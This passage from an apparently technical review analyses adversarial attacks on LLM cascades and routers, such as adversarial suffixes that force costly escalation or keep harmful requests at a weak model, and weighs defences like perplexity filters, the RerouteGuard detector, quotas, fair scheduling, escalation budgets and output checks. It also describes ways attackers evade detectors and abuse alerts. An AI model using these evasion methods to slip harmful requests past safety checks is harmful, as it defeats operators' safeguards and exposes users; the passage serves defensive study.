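There appears to be no equal-effort test of this kind for language model cascades. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) came closer with image classifiers. Its models can issue a certificate, a proof that no change to the image within a fixed limit would alter the model's answer. An attack within that limit therefore cannot push a model's accuracy below the share of images it classifies correctly with a certificate, however much effort the attacker spends.

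These cascades use the certificate as the decision module, returning the first certified answer, or the last model's answer if none is certified. Suppose the first model misclassifies an image but can't certify its answer, while the second model classifies it correctly with a certificate. The attacker changes the image slightly so that the first model can certify its wrong answer, and the cascade returns that answer. The second model would still have been right, but the cascade no longer consults it.

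On one set of handwritten digits, the best single model's accuracy would stay at or above 95.5% however much effort an attacker spent, but the attack cut the cascade's accuracy to 11.2%. A cascade of robust models can therefore be far less robust than one of its members.

This doesn't happen in every cascade. On handwritten digits, the attacked cascade's accuracy fell below the best single model's floor in seven of eight configurations, once by less than 0.1 points. On small photographs, it stayed above the floor in all seven configurations. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascade is "almost always" lower, but their results show this in only seven of 15 cases. The other eight are inconclusive because a better attack might lower the cascade's accuracy further, and the single model might do better than its floor. The models in each cascade had the same architecture, unlike the small and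 large models in a typical language model cascade.

### When the decision module adds protection

An attacker has to fool only one model to get a wrong answer from the strong model alone. To make the cascade return a wrong answer from its weak model, the attacker has to fool that model and also get the decision module to accept the answer. If the module still detects wrong answers under attack, the cascade can be more robust than its strong model.

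By the formula, this happens when the answers the module accepts are wrong less often than the strong model's answers to the same queries would be. In an invented example, an attack makes the weak model wrong on 60% of queries, and the module accepts 80% of the weak model's correct answers. The strong model, under a separate attack, is wrong on 20% of all queries and on 20% of whichever queries the cascade escalates.

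| Share of wrong answers the module accepts | Error rate among accepted answers | Cascade's error rate | Strong model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 16% | 20% |
| 13% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 48% | 38% | 20% |

The cascade is more robust only if the module catches at least 87% of the wrong answers. The required share rises as the strong model gets better, and if the strong model is never wrong, the module can't improve on it.

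The module also has to withstand the text that fools the weak model. On the gold headlines, Sun and colleagues' joint attack cut the share of correct decisions by the BERT module from 86.5% to 18%. When they used the same suffixes on a cascade with ALBERT as the module, ALBERT still made the right decision for 67% of the headlines, but the cascade was right only 52% of the time, compared with 63% for the strong model. The weak model was right only 16% of the time, so at least two-thirds of the answers that ALBERT accepted must have been wrong. A module that seems fairly accurate can therefore provide too little protection when the weak model is usually wrong.

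The best module would accept the weak model's answer only if it was at least as likely to be right as the strong model's. Confidence in the weak model's answer doesn't show how likely the strong model is to be right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found that confidence often works well anyway, but can fail when the later model is good at only some kinds of query, when the labels contain errors, or when the queries differ from the training data. An attacker can deliberately write queries that differ from the training data.

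As the first stage of a cascade, a weak model that is good at checking its own answers may be more useful than one that is right more often. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on its own but made the best first stage because it was better at recognising its own mistakes. The experiment didn't include an attacker, so it doesn't show whether the model would still recognise its mistakes if a prompt were written to prevent that.

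## Defences and what they cost

An operator can filter the text that enters a cascade, make the decision module harder to mislead, limit how much each user can use the strong model, or check answers before users see them. These defences have to be cheap because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, a defence that costs about as much per query as the strong model defeats the purpose of routing. In the earlier example, the weak stage costs 1 unit, the strong model costs 20, and 10% of queries escalate, so the average query costs 3 units. If the strong model also rewrote every query first, at the same price as answering it, the average would rise to 23 units, compared with 20 for using the strong model alone.

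Tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. An attacker who learns of a filter can search for text that gets past both the filter and the decision module. A fair test therefore tells the attacker about the filter, but few published tests do.

### Filters that trim the query

Sun and colleagues tried three filters that look for an adversarial suffix and remove it. They ran the tests on the gold headlines, with the cascade that starts with GPT-2.

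- The perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable.
- The pattern filter applies handwritten rules for abnormal strings.
- The characters-per-token filter relies on the fact that common words are often single tokens, while gibberish breaks up into many short ones.

The table shows each filter at its most lenient and strictest settings. The first figure in each cell is the share of attacks stopped, which varied with how the attack balanced errors against cost. The second is the share of clean queries the filter wrongly altered.

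| Filter | Most lenient setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14–17% / 6.6% | 59–62.5% / 24.8% |
| Characters per token | 30.5–33.5% / 14.7% | 76.5–81% / 45.5% |
| Pattern | 3.5–16% / 2% | 22–26.5% / 6.5% |

The characters-per-token filter stopped the most attacks mainly because its settings were more aggressive. When it altered 27% of clean queries, it stopped about 48% of attacks. The perplexity filter stopped more attacks while altering 25% of clean queries.

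Honest queries usually far outnumber attacks, so these false alarms can outnumber the attacks stopped. If 100 of 10,000 queries are attacks, the strictest perplexity filter stops about 61 of them and alters about 2,460 honest queries, or 40 for every attack stopped. The strictest pattern filter alters about 27 for every attack stopped. An altered query still gets an answer, but the filter may have removed important words. Sun and colleagues don't report the cascade's accuracy on clean queries after filtering, so the harm to honest users is unknown.

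The filters restored only part of the accuracy lost to the attack that aims for early exits, which had cut it from 78% to 23%. Accuracy recovered to 42% with the perplexity filter, 41.5% with the characters-per-token filter and 50% with the pattern filter. Surprisingly, the pattern filter did best even though it stopped the fewest attacks. If it had fully repaired a quarter of the queries and left the rest alone, accuracy would have been only about 37%. Removing part of a suffix may often weaken an attack without the filter being credited with stopping it.

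Sun and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside a model, to try to disrupt a carefully tuned suffix. It made little difference. Across 18 results on three datasets, accuracy under attack rose in 11, by at most 6 percentage points, and fell in the other seven, once by 11.5 points. The test favoured the defence, because the researchers added noise only to the suffix. A real operator doesn't know which part of a query is the suffix and would have to add noise to the whole query.

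Cleaning up images has also had limited success. Of the three methods that Liu and colleagues tried against their patterned frame, JPEG compression weakened the attack most, but it didn't restore normal routing.

### Text made to pass the filter

None of the suffixes in those tests was designed to evade a filter. When Shafran and colleagues designed text to evade one, their perplexity limit for routers caught none of the attacked maths questions.

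A different perplexity limit would not have helped much. Shafran and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen attacked query has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 means that some limit separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the adapted text, the average was 0.66 to 0.71 on the maths problems, depending on the router, and 0.50 to 0.55 on the other two datasets. The attacker must still aim for ordinary perplexity, because unusually low perplexity also stands out.

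Choosing a limit is hard even when the attacker doesn't adapt. Shafran and colleagues fitted their limit of 55 to maths problems, while Zhang and colleagues needed one limit for several kinds of question and set it at about 224. Their scores imply that this caught only about 5% of the maths questions with searched tokens, yet it wrongly flagged about 14% of the ordinary questions in their largest test set. A tutoring service for school maths can therefore use a much tighter filter than a general chatbot.

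An operator could instead ask a language model whether a query looks natural, or have it paraphrase every query. If this extra call costs 1 unit, the average query in the earlier example costs 4 units instead of 3, and the saving falls from 85% to 80%. Shafran and colleagues consider both methods impractical because of the extra call. They add that paraphrasing can worsen answers, since models are sensitive to wording, and that attackers can also optimise text to look natural to a language model.

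Another defence that needs little computation is to look for the same strange string in many different queries, because an attacker would like to reuse one text. But when Shafran and colleagues made a separate text for each question, with full access to the router, they moved between 96% and 100% of queries to the strong model. A check for repeated strings would therefore not prevent the attack, but it would force the attacker to run a new search for every question.

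### RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues built a detector, RerouteGuard, that blocks suspicious queries before they reach a router. It pairs each new query with four ordinary ones from its training data and estimates whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind. If at least three of the four pairs don't match, it blocks the new query.

The researchers trained the detector on pairs of ordinary queries, pairs of attacked queries and mixed pairs. Some mixed pairs contained a question and the same question with attack text in front, so the network had to learn to recognise the added text rather than rely on the topic. A version trained to judge single queries instead of pairs worked well on open-ended questions like those in its training data, but flagged more than 85% of ordinary multiple-choice and maths questions.

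With pairing, the detector was right at least 99% of the time on all four test sets. The attack texts were new to it, but they came from the same three methods as the training texts. The detector takes 9 milliseconds per query, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. Of two existing safety filters, one flagged nearly every ordinary question and the other did no better than chance.

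Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. At 2.5%, a detector that caught all 100 attacks among 10,000 queries would also block about 250 legitimate ones. These errors may affect the people who most need the strong model, because the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of 11,421 difficult but legitimate questions. The operator could send flagged queries to the weak model instead of blocking them, but that would help an attacker who wants the weak model to answer a harmful request.

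Unlike Sun and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt. In the grey-box test, the attacker's search penalised text that the detector scored as suspicious. Success rates were 80% to 100% without the detector and 0% with it. A white-box attacker, who could compute how each change affected the detector, still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time.

These figures may be too low. As printed, the formula for the white-box attack rewards text that the detector classifies as adversarial, the opposite of what the attacker wants. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers ran the attack that way, a corrected version would do better. They also didn't try rewriting the readable openings to evade the detector.

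The detector may also miss a suffix at the end of a long question, because it reads at most 256 tokens of a query and its training examples all had the attack text at the front. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector only with routers, so its performance against the suffixes that Sun and colleagues used on cascades is unknown.

### Harder decisions to mislead

Adversarial training is meant to fix the decision module itself. The operator generates attacks against the module, labels each with the correct decision, and retrains the module on them. In a cascade, the correct decision depends on the weak model's answer, which the attack can change, so the operator has to run the weak model on every training example. The attacks also go out of date as the module improves. All of this work happens during training, so queries take no more compute afterwards.

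Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training of a decision module or router. RerouteGuard, a separate detector trained on attacks, did very well against familiar methods but less well against an attacker who could search for prompts that evaded the trained detector. A retrained decision module might behave similarly.

Sun and colleagues advise operators to avoid "overly lightweight or uncalibrated" decision modules. But a larger module adds to the cost of every query, and the router experiments don't show that larger classifiers are reliably harder to fool.

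When a cascade combines several confidence signals, the rule for combining them determines which attack becomes harder. Suppose a cascade uses three signals and an attack pushes each one below its threshold half the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Forced escalation succeeds | What an attacker seeking an early exit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate if any signal is low | 87.5% | All three signals high |
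| Escalate only if all signals are low | 12.5% | One high signal |

A rule that protects the bill therefore makes it easier to keep a harmful request at the weak model.

The signals also tend to fail together, as all three confidence measures did under Liu and colleagues' frame. When Zhang and colleagues had four routers vote on each query, the attacks still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Combining signals that depend on different things, such as a confidence score and a check of the answer against a database, might work better, but these papers didn't test that.

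### What robust deferral guarantees

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, give a mathematical guarantee for a related kind of system. In learning to defer, a function called the rejector assigns each input to one of several agents, which can be models or human experts and which are already trained and stay fixed. The rejector chooses using only the input, so it resembles a router more than a cascade's decision module.

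Each assignment has a cost, which combines the chosen agent's error with the price of consulting it. The attacker can replace the input x, a list of numbers, with any x′ that satisfies

**‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ**

The left side measures the size of the change, and γ is a fixed limit. One of the attacks steers inputs to a particular agent. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who is paid per query and shares the money with the attacker.

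SARD trains the rejector for the worst change within the limit. Minimising the worst-case loss directly is computationally infeasible, so SARD minimises a substitute that is easier to compute. As the rejector approaches the lowest possible value of the substitute, it is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible worst-case loss too.

The abstract describes this as guaranteeing "optimal task allocation under adversarial perturbations", but it doesn't certify that any particular query will go to the right agent, and even the lowest possible worst-case loss may be high. A rejector trained for the worst case may also handle ordinary inputs less well.

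The guarantee fits images better than text, because a suffix adds whole tokens and can move a query's numerical representation far beyond a small γ. Montreuil and colleagues also leave attacks on the agents to other defences, but the joint attack on cascades changes both the weak model's answer and the escalation decision. A test of the method on a cascade would have to let the attacker add text freely and target both.

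### Quotas that count work

Even if an attacker can still force escalations, the operator can limit the damage. In the earlier queueing example, with each account limited to ten queries a minute, an attacker needed 258 accounts to fill the pool with ordinary queries, but only 12 when combining forced escalation with long answers.

A quota on strong-model tokens removes this advantage. An account that sends ten ordinary queries a minute uses about 1,680 strong-model tokens, so the operator could set the limit there. The attacker then gets at most 1,680 tokens a minute from each account, whatever the prompts, and needs 258 accounts again. But an honest user who asks several hard questions in a row would run out after the fourth. An hourly allowance would let that user ask more of them in a row, but it would also let an attacker use an hour's tokens at once.

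The system doesn't know how long an answer will be until the model finishes it. It can subtract the tokens from the quota afterwards, in which case the last answer may exceed the quota, or reserve enough beforehand for the longest answer it allows. An output cap limits the error either way. Even if the operator still counts only requests, lowering the cap from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 means the attacker needs 48 accounts instead of 12, but honest users who need long answers get incomplete ones.

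### Fair scheduling

A quota turns users away even when machines are idle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, avoid this waste by changing who goes next. They measure the service each client has received in weighted tokens:

**service = input weight × input tokens + output weight × output tokens**

Output tokens have the higher weight because they take more work.

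The virtual token counter is a scheduler that keeps a running total of each client's use. It updates the total as the model works, so it doesn't need the length of an answer in advance. When the batch has room, the scheduler picks the waiting client with the lowest total. Heavy users therefore wait behind light ones, but a heavy user can have the whole machine if no one else is waiting. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises that client's total so that it can't take over the machine because of the time it was away.

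Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on unfairness. While two clients both have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive is at most

**2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × M)**

M is the largest number of tokens that fit in a running batch. Suppose each input token has a weight of 1, each output token has a weight of 2, inputs are at most 4,000 tokens long, and M is 20,000. The difference then never exceeds 80,000 weighted tokens, the equivalent of 40,000 output tokens, however long the attack lasts. This limit is at most twice the best that any comparable scheduler could guarantee.

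A saboteur with one account therefore can't crowd out everyone else for long. But the scheduler is fair to accounts, not people. If an attacker has *m* accounts and *n* honest clients are waiting, the attacker's long-run share of the machine is about

**m ÷ (m + n)**

An attacker with 100 accounts competing against 100 honest clients gets half the capacity. The scheduler also doesn't interrupt an answer once the model has started it, so long answers stay in the batch until they end or reach the length cap. In a cascade, the scheduler would have to run at the strong model's pool, where the shortage occurs.

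*Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts can be an unfair measure, because many short requests aren't equivalent to a few long ones with the same total. It proposes separate counters for fairness to users and for resource use, with predictions to help balance them. An attacker might try to skew those predictions, as with a router's estimate of difficulty.

### Escalation budgets

The operator can also cap the number of escalations. Suppose that honest users send 1,000 queries an hour, of which 100 escalate, and the operator sets the budget at exactly 100 escalations an hour. An attacker then adds 110 queries, of which 91% escalate, so 200 queries compete for 100 places. If the system fills the places at random,

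**share of honest hard queries that get the strong model = budget ÷ (honest escalations + forced escalations)**

This comes to 100 ÷ 200. The attacker has used half the budget, and half of the honest users with hard questions get an answer that the decision module has already rejected, or whatever else the operator's overload policy provides. Traffic rose by only 11%, and the bill for the strong model stayed the same.

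If the policy allows 10% of queries to escalate, the cascade keeps its control plane integrity as Shafran and colleagues define it, because only 100 of the 1,110 queries (9%) reached the strong model. A cap can therefore satisfy the policy while the attack succeeds against other users.

Budgets for individual users avoid this. If each account can escalate two queries an hour, an attacker with one account gets two escalations, however many queries they send. Honest users keep their own allowances as long as the strong model has capacity for everyone's. To exhaust that capacity, the attacker needs more accounts:

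**accounts needed = spare strong-model capacity ÷ escalation budget per account**

In the queueing example, the strong model could handle another 1,080 escalations a minute, and 119 accounts sending forced escalations were enough to use up that capacity. Limiting each account to two escalations a minute raises the number of accounts needed to 540. That is a serious obstacle if each account needs a payment card, but a minor one if a script can create accounts for free.

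In the extreme case that Shafran and colleagues describe, the attacker creates a new account for every query. The operator could give new accounts a smaller budget, but honest new users would then get worse answers.

Shafran and colleagues suggest a variant in which the system adjusts each user's threshold so that a roughly constant fraction of that user's queries reaches the strong model. This allows heavy users more escalations than a fixed cap would. But an attacker who wants 100 escalations at a limit of 10% can get them by also sending 900 easy questions. Those questions cost little, so limiting the fraction protects the strong model's capacity only if the system also limits the total number of queries.

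Individual budgets also give attackers a new target. If a web page contains text that forces escalation, each visit by an honest user's assistant uses up some of that user's budget. The page's author could cut that user off from the strong model without having an account.

### Alerts on unusual escalation

Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring for abnormal escalation. Suppose 10% of queries normally escalate and the system raises an alert when at least 8 of an account's last 20 queries did. If all honest users had the same 10% rate, about one check in 2,400 would raise an alert by chance, so checking 100,000 honest accounts once each would flag about 40. The real number would be higher because some people regularly ask hard questions, so an alert is a better reason to review an account than to block it.

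An attacker who knows the rule can keep each account at seven escalations in 20, or spread the attack over many accounts. The total escalation rate would still rise, but the operator couldn't tell from it which accounts were responsible.

Operators should also look for unusually low escalation rates, because attacks that aim for early exits can lower them. But one version of the joint attack on SQuAD kept the rate close to normal while making most of the answers wrong. To catch that, the operator would have to compare a random sample of accepted answers with the strong model's answers to the same queries. Sampling 1% of queries adds at most 0.2 units to the average cost of 3 in the earlier example.

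### The same check at every exit

Limits on escalation don't stop an attacker who wants a harmful answer from the weak model, but a separate output check can if the operator applies it to all answers from every model.

The defences that Sun and colleagues tested didn't include an output check, so I can only estimate its effect. Their joint attack got harmful answers to 82% of requests. A check that caught 90% of those answers would reduce the share to about 8%, still above the 3% that the cascade produced without an attack. Returning to 3% would require catching at least 96%. These estimates assume that the attack doesn't affect the check. An adapting attacker would look for prompts that produce harmful answers the check misses, so a test should give the attacker access to the check and count the harmful answers that reach the user.

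The table shows the cost in the earlier example, where the average query costs 3 units without a check and a query to the strong model costs 20. The last column is for an operator who would also check the strong model's answers when using it alone.

| Cost of the check | Average cost per query | Saving against the strong model without a check | Saving against the strong model with the same check |
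|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 8 | 60% | 68% |
| 20 | 23 | −15% | 42.5% |

A small classifier costs almost nothing compared with what the cascade saves, but using the strong model as the judge removes the saving unless the operator would have paid for the judge anyway. Either check also rejects some harmless answers, and if it needs the whole text, honest users can't see the answer as the model writes it.

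The operator then has to decide what to do when the weak model's answer fails the check. Escalating the query gives an honest user another chance, but it also lets an attacker reach the strong model just by provoking an answer that the check rejects. Refusing the query prevents this but leaves the honest user without an answer.

The operator can also send risky requests straight to the model that refuses most reliably, even if they look easy. In the router experiments of Zhang and colleagues, about 43% of harmful prompts got a harmful answer on the matrix-factorisation router without any attack. If every prompt had gone to GPT-4o, the share would have been about 10%. A classifier that recognised 80% of the prompts and let the rest go to Mixtral would lower the share only to about 24%, and most of the remaining harmful answers would come from the prompts it missed. An attacker would therefore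 concentrate on disguising the request from the classifier.

This is affordable if the classifier flags few queries. Suppose the classifier costs 0.1 units per query and the system sends every flagged query directly to the strong model. If the classifier flags 2% of queries, including false alarms, the average cost rises from 3 to about 3.4 units, and the saving falls from 85% to 83%. If it flags 10%, the average cost is 4.8 units and the saving is 76%. The cost is lower if the model that refuses most reliably isn't the most expensive one.

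The rule also makes it easy to force escalation, because a user may only have to mention a sensitive subject. Escalation budgets limit this abuse, but when a user's budget runs out, the system should refuse or delay further risky requests rather than send them to the weak model.
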